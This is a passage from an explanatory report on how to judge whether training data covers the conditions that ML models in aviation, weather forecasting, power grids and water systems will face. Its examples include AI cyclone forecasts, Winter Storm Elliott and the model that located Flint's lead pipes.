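The 60% reduction is smaller than the one before it, which removed 99.7% of the original combinations by dropping the variation in two variables, the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed. Stefani and colleagues argue that the previous advice does not describe the geometry of an encounter, and that the other aircraft never climbed or descended in their scenarios. But VerticalCAS takes both variables as inputs. A network might give good advice after eight kinds of previous advice and bad advice after the ninth, and a ratio of 1 would not reveal the failure. If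 the other aircraft can also climb at 3,200 ft/min, the gap can close twice as fast, and the altitude limit reaches 1,500 ft after 13 seconds instead of 26.

The rule about aircraft moving apart is also more doubtful than the altitude limit. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 300 ft below the other one and descending slowly, with 50 seconds left. It is moving away, so the check ignores the encounter. If the network wrongly advised a climb, the aircraft could close the gap in about six seconds at its full climb rate. A pilot reviewing the constraints might want to keep these encounters in the check, because unnecessary advice could turn them into conflicts.

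The check applies to test scenarios that someone has already run. Stefani and colleagues note that a filled bin proves only that the system has been in those conditions, not that it behaved correctly. The bins, the physical constraints and the list of missing combinations can be used unchanged for training data. However, a model can hardly learn from one row per combination, so a minimum number of separate encounters would be a more useful requirement. A training set also needs the encounters that the constraints remove, because the network has to learn when to give no advice. The DLR team can run a missing encounter in a simulator, but a grid operator who lacks storm data cannot make a storm happen.

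### What EASA's research project found

EASA wants the test data to be complete and representative of the whole ODD, and it commissioned the MLEAP project partly to find out how developers can demonstrate this. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), has a long chapter on the question. It draws on more than 80 references and tests methods on tables, images and speech.

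None of the tested methods measured completeness or representativeness on its own, since most measure data quality in general. All required careful expert analysis, and the MLEAP Consortium concluded that no single method is enough. It recommends checking the data against the operational design domain before training, then using the trained model to look for problems. Neuron coverage, which uses the trained model, identifies which parts of a neural network respond to at least one example. This can help engineers find weak spots in the network, but it doesn't show which weather conditions are missing from the data.

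In one experiment, a team examined 94.4 million rows of data for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They had no domain expert to ask, so they divided the distance between aircraft into four arbitrary bins.

| Distance between aircraft | Class | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 ft | Extreme risk | 2.56% |
| 501 to 1,000 ft | High risk | 2.56% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 ft | Average risk | 0% |
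| Over 2,000 ft | Safe | 94.87% |

The MLEAP report calls the result a glaring error and attributes it to the classes. The data is a lookup table calculated at fixed distances. The row counts are consistent with 39 distances, with one in each of the two closest classes, none in the third and 37 beyond 2,000 ft. The share of rows in each class therefore reflects how the table's designers spaced the distances and doesn't measure how often drones meet at each one. The report also gives the dataset full marks for having rows in all four classes, although its own count shows one is empty. A reviewer who knew the system would probably have spotted both problems.

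Another experiment shows that representativeness and coverage can conflict. In recordings for a system that transcribes air traffic radio, women spoke 49.5% of the controllers' samples, while the team's reference figure for women among controllers was 20%. The team judged this inadequate representation, but the additional recordings of women probably help a model that has to understand every controller. The MLEAP Consortium recognises this trade-off in general terms, noting that developers have to increase the share of rare cases for a model to learn them.

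The May 2024 report describes the whole field as immature. Two years later, Stefani and colleagues still found no standard engineering method for getting from an ODD to evidence of coverage.

### What experts decide in each measure

Each of these measures has settings that the data cannot determine. The table lists one such setting for each measure, with an example of how a poor choice would mislead a utility.

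| Measure | What the expert decides | Example of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | Where the behaviour of the system changes | A bin for "below 5 °C" counts as covered although no day was colder than 0 °C |
| *t*-way coverage | How many variables can act together, and which combinations are impossible | Someone rules out full sun with snow on the ground, and the model never sees a bright winter noon |
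| Uncovered patterns | How many separate events are enough | Thirty pump readings pass, but all come from one pump |
| Convex hull | Whether the region between two groups of records is safe | A turbine runs safely below and above a speed at which it shakes, and the hull includes that speed |
| Density estimate | How far one record's evidence extends | Wide bumps at 0 and 20 °C hide the absence of mild days |
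| Distance to the training data | How much each variable matters | A pump's age gets no weight because all the pumps in the records were new |

A data scientist can test how sensitive a result is to such a setting by changing the setting and counting again. If moving a bin edge by 2 °C reduces coverage from 95% to 70%, the choice of edge is worth discussing with control room staff.

### Full coverage with a variable missing

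A coverage figure, like the kernel method, is based only on the listed variables, so no setting can make up for an omitted variable. Suppose the developer of a demand model lists temperature, cloud and time of day, with four bins each. The records fill all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so coverage is 100%. An engineer then adds rooftop solar capacity, also with four bins. All the records come from a year when capacity was in the lowest bin, so they fill only 64 of the 256 combinations, and coverage drops to 25% even though the records and the model are unchanged.

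Pairwise coverage would give a weaker warning. All 48 pairwise combinations of the original three variables are filled. Adding capacity creates another 48, of which 12 are filled, so coverage falls to 60 of 96, or 62.5%.

The digit experiment shows the same effect with a real model. Cody and colleagues did not list rotation as a variable. Only the 25 regions of appearance depended on rotation, and when the team left them out in early trials, coverage did not correlate with the model's errors. Even with the regions included, the network got 79% of the covered images wrong at 90 degrees. If the team had listed the angle, every rotated image would have been uncovered, because all the training images were upright.

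Large errors on covered records are therefore a useful clue that a variable is missing. A developer can collect the worst errors and ask a domain expert what they have in common. This method works only after the model has made such errors and somebody has kept the records, so it cannot find a variable that has not yet changed.

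## Conditions that are rare or have never been recorded

Coverage checks produce a list of missing conditions, but the developer may have no way to record them. Suppose a region has one severe cold snap every five winters, equally likely to fall on any day of a 90-day winter. The chance that it falls on a given four-day holiday weekend is 4 in 90, so the two coincide about once in 5 × 90/4 ≈ 112 years. Demand records from even 30 years ago would be of little use, because few homes had heat pumps then.

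Careful operation makes dangerous conditions even rarer in the records. An operator who sees a pump overheating shuts it down, so the log contains the first minutes of overheating but not what would have followed.

The model then has to extrapolate from milder conditions. Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence on whether it can, because researchers have decades of global records and can deliberately remove the extremes from the training data.

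### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the records. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours. Its training data covered 1979–2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

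The team measured each cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure, since stronger cyclones have lower pressure. They made four reduced training sets and trained five copies of the network on each of the four sets and on the full set. They then tested all 25 networks on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. These storms had pressures below 970 hPa.

| Training set | Records removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
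|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the records, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Those with such pressure in that basin | In that basin, much better than with no strong cyclones anywhere |
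| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressure in that basin | In that basin, much better than with no strong cyclones anywhere |

The 988 hPa limit removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. Removing data at random had little effect, so the poor forecasts in the third row came from the missing storms rather than from having less data.

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. For each training set, five networks run from 51 slightly different starting states produced 255 forecasts of the storm. Almost all the forecasts from the full and randomly reduced sets reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the set without strong cyclones had Lee weaken at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. An emergency planner using these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in them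 would have indicated that this was wrong.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem either. The network trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, storm paths and the strength of weaker cyclones.

Keeping strong tropical cyclones from other basins in the training data helped a great deal. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and for three of the 13 they matched the networks trained on all the data. Examples of low pressure alone were not enough, because all the training sets included deep mid-latitude storms, some with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases, and wind relates to pressure differently in the two types.

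The experiment used one kind of event and one network that needs relatively little compute, and the test storms were much stronger than any in the training data. A demand model has to extrapolate much less when tomorrow is one degree colder than any day in its records. Sun and colleagues expect newer weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but did not test them.

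### Do AI models miss record heat?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real extremes. The paper counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it exceeded every value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, although one heatwave can produce many of them at neighbouring places and times.

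The AI models GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better on average than HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF. For record-breaking events, however, HRES was better than all the AI models at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI forecasts of heat records were too cool, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

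A reply from Leipzig and Exeter disputes that explanation. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that the AI models in the earlier comparison minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 30 °C and a 10% chance of reaching 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is

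0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31 °C.

If the temperature reaches 40 °C, the forecast is 9 °C too low even though the model worked as intended. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme heat.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2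 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

The result depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are compared with. One reconstruction of 2022 contained 622,799 heat records and another 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When forecasts were compared with ERA5, the physics-based ensemble sometimes did better on records than the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles did better again when the comparison used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast.

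The reply makes it hard to argue that AI models are generally worse at record heat, but it does not settle whether they have a soft cap, because a forecast of the average falls further short on more extreme days even without one. Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast with HRES on the far smaller set of cases where both forecast a record, and HRES still did better. The reply's argument explains this result less easily, because an accurate forecast of the average should do well on cases chosen that way. The team is now testing probabilistic AI models too, according to Physics World.

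The cyclone experiment suggests that the AI ensembles did well partly because their training data included similar conditions from other places. For example, a temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid. Deleting all strong tropical cyclones from the training data left no such examples from any region.

A model can also forecast one aspect of an extreme event well and another poorly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, forecast cyclone positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated peak winds, and ECMWF's ensemble was closer to the reference. The wind strengths forecast by the AI models remained close to those in ERA5, which is known to underestimate cyclones, even after further training on newer data.

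*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, forecast typhoon paths better than traditional numerical models overall, but worse when a typhoon turned suddenly. A utility therefore needs test results for the quantity and event that could harm its system.

### What went wrong in Winter Storm Elliott

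During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's demand forecasts were too low by about 9,000 MW on 23 December 2022 and roughly 11,000 MW the next morning, according to Sotkiewicz's figures. The consultancy ScottMadden reports that Duke Energy Carolinas also underestimated load, by around 10%.

Published figures for the forecast error on the first day, 23 December, differ. PA Environment Daily (2023), citing PJM's summary of its review, says the forecasts for both days were about 8% below the actual peak. A shortfall of 9,000 MW on the first day would be 6.6% of the actual load. An early news report put demand 10% above the forecast. Some of these figures may refer to forecasts made at different hours.

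PJM's summary lists both the volatile weather and the holiday weekend as forecasting challenges. This is consistent with a lack of comparable past days, but it does not establish that missing records caused the error. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reports that the cold intensified far faster than anticipated, so temperature forecasts that were too mild may have caused part of the error.

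A developer can separate the two causes by running the same model again with the measured temperatures. Suppose the original forecast was 9,000 MW too low and the new one is only 3,000 MW too low. The weather forecast accounts for 6,000 MW of the error, and more records of cold holidays could reduce only the remaining 3,000 MW.

PJM's operators recognised that the forecast was uncertain and called for more generation than the expected load and reserves required. Many plants then failed. Early on 24 December, 57 GW of PJM's capacity was out of service, so a perfect demand forecast would not have removed the danger.

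The *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC, covered a much larger area and found that 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment. Grid operators in the southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, the largest controlled cut in the history of the eastern grid. In announcing the findings, NERC emphasised cold-weather standards for the power system and more reliable gas infrastructure.

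PJM adjusted its short-term forecasting before the next winter. In January 2024, a cold spell that began around another holiday weekend brought a peak of 134,777 MW, and the forecast error stayed within PJM's 3% threshold, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). The result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of how well PJM forecasts extreme cold on a holiday, because the peak came on a Wednesday, two days after the holiday.

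### Collecting and borrowing records

A utility can collect the missing records by keeping its meters and sensors working through storms, saving the forecasts it used, and having operators note every intervention while they remember it. But if a condition occurs once in 20 years, collecting five examples would take about a century.

Records from other utilities can shorten the wait for examples of a rare condition. If 20 utilities each experienced the condition independently once in 20 years, together they would record about one example a year. Neighbouring utilities are not independent, however, because one storm can hit them all.

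The borrowed records also have to come from systems that respond for the same reasons. A freezing holiday in a region with gas heating has the right temperature and calendar, but it does not show what happens when electric resistance heaters switch on. The deep storms in the cyclone experiment posed the same problem, since they had the right pressure but different physics. An engineer who knows both regions has to choose which records to borrow.

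A developer could instead give the few available records more weight in training. This increases the penalty for errors on rare examples, but as Sun and colleagues note, it cannot help with a condition that has no examples.

### Simulated and synthetic records

A simulator can produce conditions that nobody wants to create in a real plant or grid. A reactor developer can simulate a pipe break, and a grid engineer can simulate the loss of two lines during a storm. The simulated data also has exact labels, since the engineer chose which fault to introduce.

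A model trained on simulated data will also learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a grid simulator adds 1 GW of demand for each degree below −5 °C, but the real increase is 1.5 GW because of resistance heaters. At −15 °C, the simulated increase is 10 GW and the real one is 15 GW. A model trained on the simulated days would forecast 5 GW too little demand at that temperature, even though the coverage measure would show no gap in the data there.

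If the training and test sets both contain simulated cold days, the model can score perfectly by reproducing the simulator's mistakes. The developer should mark simulated records and keep them out of the final test. Real storms or equipment trips that were not used to tune the simulator make a better test. A good result on a mild event is only partial evidence about a severe one, because a pump or controller may behave differently near its limits.

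Ordinary simulation also produces few examples of very rare events. Sun and colleagues suggest combining physics-based models with rare-event sampling, which concentrates on runs that are heading towards the event. Suppose a run must pass three stages to reach the event, each with a 1 in 100 chance, so that the event occurs in about one run in a million. Out of 1,000 runs, about ten pass the first stage. The engineer makes 100 slightly varied copies of each of these, and about ten of the 1,000 copies pass the second stage. Copying those ten in the same way for the third stage gives about ten examples of the event from 3,000 partial runs. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million full runs. The ten examples may share most of their history, in which case they contain less information than ten independent ones.

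Engineers can also simulate altered versions of real events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to calculate which small changes to the starting conditions would steer the storm towards a chosen outcome. The altered Fiona turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar storms by altering four other hurricanes.

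Hakim and Agrawal list training data and infrastructure design among the uses of storms altered to produce extreme outcomes. But the search for these storms can produce some that are extreme only because of errors in the weather model, so a meteorologist should check them with a different physics-based model before a utility trains an AI model on them.

Generative AI models could produce synthetic records more cheaply. But Sun and colleagues say that these models have not been shown to produce realistic weather extremes beyond their training data, and that repeatedly training them on their own output can make them worse. A model trained only on records of mild winters has no independent information about how a grid behaves in a severe one.

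### Physical constraints

Another remedy is to penalise a model during training when it violates a physical law. Sun and colleagues examined one such law for cyclones, the gradient-wind balance:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV.

Here *g* is gravity, *V* the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre and *f* a factor for the Earth's rotation. The pressure surface is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and it dips towards the centre of the storm. At 100 km from the centre and about 20° latitude, a wind of 50 m/s requires a slope of about 2.8 m per km, while a wind of 25 m/s requires 0.8 m per km.

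Both storms obey the law, so enforcing it would not help the model predict which one will occur. In the experiment, the networks trained on all storms forecast Category 5 storms far better than those trained without strong storms, although both groups violated the balance near the centre about equally. So the violation was probably not the main reason for the failure.

Constraints are more useful where they determine the answer. In a closed section of water pipe, the flow out must equal the flow in unless there is a leak, and this holds at flows the plant has never recorded. Demand for water has no comparable law, because it depends on what customers do.

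Zhang and colleagues see promise in hybrid models that keep the physical equations and use machine learning for selected parts. A plant engineer would have to decide which equations remain valid in an emergency. For instance, a formula for liquid flow can fail when the liquid starts to boil.

### Choosing scenarios from possible harm

In a hazard analysis, experts start from an outcome they want to prevent and identify the conditions that could cause it. They can use the same fault trees and failure tables that help them choose variables to find situations for training and testing the model. Control room operators might start with "reserves run out" and list high demand, failed power stations and neighbouring grids that cannot export power.

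Separate probabilities for these conditions can be very misleading. Suppose deep cold occurs in 1% of winter hours. In deep cold, each of the three conditions has a 50% chance, and at other times each has a 0.5% chance. Each then occurs in about 1% of all hours. If they were independent, all three would coincide in about one hour in a million. Because cold causes all of them, the actual figure is

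0.01 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.00125, or one hour in 800.

During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM exported power to the Tennessee Valley Authority and two Duke utilities, then had to curtail most exports during its own emergency, according to the American Public Power Association. A scenario that assumed normal imports would have overestimated the power available to those neighbours.

Experts can also miss important scenarios. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes the studies PJM made before the winter. PJM found enough generation under every condition it studied, including an extreme load forecast, a gas pipeline disruption and the loss of several lines. Its capacity-market studies also assumed that risk is greatest at peak load, usually in summer. According to the report, recent events contradict this assumption.

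The same review suggests a better variable for predicting plant failures, the number of days since a plant last ran. Of the units that had not run for at least four weeks, 70.5% had a forced outage during the storm. Before the storm, 99% of generation owners had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist, so checklist completion would hardly distinguish between plants. A developer could test days since last run as an input, and PJM's planners could include simultaneous failures of idle plants in their next scenario.

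Hazard analysis identifies a condition for the developer to test, but it doesn't provide a label for how the real system would respond. Someone still has to find a comparable event, simulate the condition, or decide that the model must not operate under it.

### Limiting use and detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a gap in the data remains, the safest response is to exclude the missing conditions from the model's operational design domain. A demand model might be approved for ordinary days down to −10 °C but for holidays only down to 0 °C. Software can check these limits before showing a forecast. If the excluded days are rare, excluding them has little effect on normal operation, but control room staff must then handle the hardest days without the model.

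Nobody will have listed every unfamiliar condition in advance. A detector compares each new input with the training records, using the same distance, density or affinity measures that help to assess coverage. When the input is too unusual, the detector warns the operator or blocks the forecast.

Such warnings can be wrong very often. The aviation researchers' affinity method can limit false rejections to 10% of conditions like those in the records. Suppose a model makes one forecast a day and meets two unfamiliar days a year. Even if the detector catches both, it will also flag about 36 familiar days, so only two of its 38 warnings will be correct. With a forecast every five minutes, the same limit would allow about 29 false warnings a day. A more tolerant detector gives fewer false warnings but misses more unfamiliar conditions.

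The cyclone experiment shows a more basic limitation. A detector that checks only current inputs can miss unfamiliar conditions that develop later in the forecast. In one set of tests, the team started each forecast a day before the storm crossed the 988 hPa limit. A check of the starting pressure would have found nothing unusual, because the storm was still within the training range. It then had to become stronger than any storm in the training data.

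A simple range check could have missed the storm even after it passed the limit, because the training data included pressures below 988 hPa, though only outside the tropics. The detector would have needed to check pressure together with latitude or storm type.

Another approach is to run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. In the Hurricane Lee test, however, every forecast from networks trained without strong cyclones wrongly showed the storm weakening. Zhang and colleagues found that even AI models with different designs tended to make errors on the same records, possibly because they had learned from the same data. A second model is a more useful check if it relies on different records or on physical equations.

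### Handing over to a person or another system

A warning helps only if something else can take over. For a weather or demand forecast, the backup could be a physics-based model, a simpler formula or an experienced forecaster. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physics-based weather models alongside AI models. Running both all the time also gives operators a record of which did better in which conditions.

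A utility should test its fallback separately, because a conventional system can fail in the same event. Hydro-Québec's oldest demand model was wrong during the 2024 heatwave, although its neural network was right. The heat study found that a simple statistical correction reduced the share of records missed by the physics-based ensemble from 39–45% to 9–16%. The utility should correct known biases in its fallback before relying on it.

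Whether a person can take over from the model depends on how much time there is. If a power station needs 12 hours to start, a warning at 6 p.m. gives the control room time to prepare for the next morning's peak, but a warning at 5 a.m. comes too late. A controller that adjusts a valve every second cannot wait for a person, so it needs an automatic safe state, such as holding the last safe setting or shutting the pump down. An engineer has to choose that state, because stopping cooling water could be more dangerous than letting it run.

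Operators also need practice forecasting themselves. If the model handles every ordinary day, they may have to forecast only during the worst storm of the decade. The control room can run regular drills without the model, including on past storms, and compare the operators' decisions with what happened.

### Reopening the list of variables

A detector can check only the variables it receives, so it may miss a change to the plant itself, as with a growing amount of rooftop solar. Suppose a waterworks replaces fixed-speed pumps with variable-speed ones. Pump speed was constant in the old records, and nobody included it as an input. The power that such a pump uses is roughly proportional to the cube of its speed, so at 80% speed it uses

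0.8³ = 0.51,

or about half its former power. A model that had learned to treat low power as a sign of a blocked inlet would now raise false alarms. If the old records contain real blockages, half power is within the recorded range and the detector sees nothing unusual.

The engineer who approves the new pumps knows about the change before any data arrive. The approval form can require the engineer to list the models that use readings from that equipment and to note whether a constant has become a variable or any reading has changed meaning. If so, the developer adds pump speed as an input, collects records at the new speeds and repeats the coverage check. Until the model passes a new test, the waterworks can use it only when the pumps run at full speed, or return to its previous alarm rules.

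## Who makes these choices and who answers for them

An engineer who approves new pumps for a waterworks signs a form and answers for the decision. There may be no one who does the same for the model that monitors those pumps. A data scientist may have picked the input variables and a vendor may have picked which years of records to use, while a manager decides whether crews act on the warnings.

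### When developers consult experts

Two interview studies describe how developers and domain experts divide the work, mostly in fields such as health care and farming. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 people who build AI systems, 23 of them for India, 16 for the United States and 14 for East and West Africa. The researchers searched the transcripts for "data cascades", their term for data problems that compound and cause harm later in a project. They found that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The table gives the four causes.

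| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world interfered with the data | 54.7% | Wind and rain moved traffic cameras, and the model stopped detecting violations |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model of poaching learned from records that left out most attacks |
| Developers and their partners had conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field staff left GPS recorders on one reading an hour instead of one every five minutes |
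| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format |

Developers who lacked knowledge of the field still had to define the correct labels, choose variables and decide which records to discard or merge. Several developers worked with experts, but mainly to collect data or find out why a model had failed. In the poaching project, wildlife patrollers disputed the predicted locations only after the team had deployed the model. The patrols were already short of staff, so following the predictions could have left other areas unguarded.

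These percentages come from developers' own accounts, and the team recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts. The 43.4% is therefore the share of interviewees who described such a problem, and the share of all projects affected could be quite different. The interviews also date from 2020.

*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on 68 interviews with developers who build AI for places with few resources. These developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that this wastes the experts' skill and that experts should help create the datasets and the models.

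The earlier interviews suggest another reason for poor records. One founder described a community health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data, and had lost the motivation to do so. A maintenance crew that has to fill in extra fields for a model, but gets no extra time and never sees the results, could easily react the same way. Both studies rely on what developers said, so the experts' own accounts are mostly missing.

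Experts have done more in recent industrial studies. In the 2026 study of the cable trencher, four experts proposed causes and the researchers built variables to test them. In the 2025 study of printhead lifetimes, Canon's engineers helped decide which records to discard. These teams had set out to use expert knowledge, though, so they are probably not typical.

### The search for Flint's lead pipes

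Even a well-designed model is of little use if the people in charge ignore it, as happened in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River, and officials failed to treat the water against corrosion. Lead got into the drinking water from service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water mains. The city had to replace every lead or galvanised steel line, but nobody knew where they all were.

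*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the model that university researchers built to find lead pipes in Flint, Michigan. The model predicted whether any part of a home's water service line was hazardous, either the public part under the street or the private part that runs into the basement. Its inputs included the age, value and location of buildings on the city's 55,893 plots of land, water test results, the city's old pipe records, and state inspections of the private part in more than 3,000 homes.

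The pipe records were on annotated maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards from the water department's basement. Some entries read "Copper/Lead" with no explanation. The researchers compared these with pipes that crews had checked and worked out that the second word usually described the public part of the line. Of 1,489 checked homes listed simply as copper, 365 (25%) had lead or galvanised steel somewhere in the line. Crews had mostly checked homes where they expected lead, so the error rate across the city was probably lower. The researchers used the records as an input and took the labels from inspections and excavations, so the model could learn how well the records predicted the actual pipe material.

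The first excavations were also misleading because officials had picked homes with high lead readings and vulnerable residents. Of the first 171 homes, 165 had lead in the public part of the line. In November 2016, the team estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing, which later proved far too high. The researchers recognised that these homes were unrepresentative and asked officials for a cheaper way to sample the rest of the city.

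Water experts and contractors suggested hydrovac inspection, in which a crew loosens the soil with a jet of water, sucks it up and looks at the pipe. It cost as little as $250. A full excavation cost $2,500 if the pipe turned out to be safe and $5,000 if the crew replaced it. Inspecting first therefore adds $250 when the line is hazardous and saves $2,250 when it is safe. If *p* is the probability of a hazardous line, inspecting first is cheaper on average when

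2,250 × (1 − p) > 250 × p, or p < 0.9.

This assumes that the inspection works, but hydrovac crews could not dig through pavement and failed to expose the pipe 20–25% of the time.

Crews entered their findings in an app, and the researchers used these new labels to update the model. XGBoost estimated the probability that each line was hazardous. A second statistical layer adjusted for location, pulling the estimates for voting precincts with few excavations towards the city average. The researchers then chose more homes to inspect, some at random and some because they were of particular interest. They had wide discretion over inspections but much less over replacements, which were politically and logistically harder.

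The model's AUC averaged 0.94 on homes kept out of training. Abernethy and colleagues chose these test homes at random, so some were probably close neighbours of homes in the training set, which makes the test easier. In a later paper, *Getting the Lead Out*, Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) say they avoided this by separating training and test homes by whole neighbourhoods.

Abernethy and colleagues also simulated the programme on about 6,500 homes that crews had already checked. In the actual programme, 18.8% of replacement visits found a safe pipe. When the researchers chose both inspections and replacements in the simulation, the share was 2%, and each successful replacement cost 10.7% less.

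### A new contractor ignores the model

By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The city then hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme. By mid-December 2018, crews had checked another 10,531 properties and found hazardous pipes at 1,567, or 15%.

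AECOM did not use the model's predictions. Its project manager, Alan Wong, said the firm had received only a map of the city coloured by risk. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his group had offered a database with a score for every address, and that Wong had not answered five emails. AECOM signed its contract after the old management team's had ended, so the two teams never worked together.

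Mayor Karen Weaver also changed the plan. She wanted crews to work in every ward and to dig at every house on the chosen blocks, partly because residents complained when a crew dug at a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. In mid-2018, workers found lead in pipes that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes. Weaver then dropped hydrovac inspection and had crews fully dig up the lines. This made the labels more reliable but each check much more expensive.

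The hit rate would probably have fallen anyway, since crews had already worked in the areas with the most lead. But plenty of lead remained. From January to August 2018, crews found lead at 156 of the 163 homes where they dug in the Fifth Ward, and at 46 of 1,220 in the Second Ward.

Webb and colleagues compare the excavation results with predictions made from data collected before 2018. In the five precincts with the most excavations, the predictions imply about 300 hazardous lines in 1,565 digs, and crews found about 130. In the five precincts with the highest predicted risk, crews dug only 74 times and nearly always found a hazardous line. The model overestimated the risk in the safer precincts but correctly identified where to dig first.

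Webb and colleagues put the cost of replacing *N* lines at hit rate *r* at

C = 5,000N + 3,000N × (1/r − 1),

with $3,000 for each excavation that finds a safe pipe. At a hit rate of 70% each replacement costs about $6,300, and at 15% it costs $22,000. The second figure is too high for 2018 as a whole, because some of that year's checks used the cheaper hydrovac method. Still, the change of management probably affected costs far more than the 10.7% that the researchers had hoped to save by choosing homes better.

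Webb and colleagues were assessing their own model. *Getting the Lead Out*, a University of Michigan profile with the same title as their paper, describes the company that grew out of the work. However, the excavation counts come from public records, and the ward figures in the press show the same pattern.

Whether Weaver made the wrong choice depends on the goal. She wanted every household to know for certain what its pipe was made of, and Wong doubted that residents would trust a computer model. If a city will eventually dig up every line, a model cannot reduce the number of digs, but crews can use it to decide which homes to visit first. In 2018, families in the riskiest areas waited while crews confirmed copper pipes elsewhere.

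### What happened after 2018

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had taken the city to court over the programme, and the state said it would suspend payments. The city agreed to use the model again in 2019. According to Webb and colleagues, the hit rate then nearly returned to its earlier level. Michigan Public (2019) reported that Weaver still aimed to excavate every line.

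By July 2025, Flint had excavated more than 28,000 properties and replaced nearly 11,000 lead lines, all that its settlement with NRDC covered (State of Michigan, *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance*, 2025). Crews found roughly 500 more lead lines during the work and finished replacing them in 2026 (State of Michigan, 2026).

The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* gives the final counts. Of about 31,930 addresses, 11,600 had their lines replaced and 18,950 had copper throughout. The city disconnected the other 1,380 lines because the owners refused access or could not be found. Between 36% and 41% of the lines were hazardous, depending on what the disconnected ones were made of. That is close to the 40% the University of Michigan attributes to the model. But even 41% is only about 13,000 lines, well below the team's estimate of November 2016. One reason is probably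 that about a third of Flint's homes were empty, which the team had named as a source of uncertainty.

A later estimate was more accurate. In a court filing reported in January 2019, Schwartz estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Crews had replaced about 7,800 lines by then. Based on the final count, about 3,800 hazardous lines remained, or 5,200 if all the disconnected lines were hazardous.

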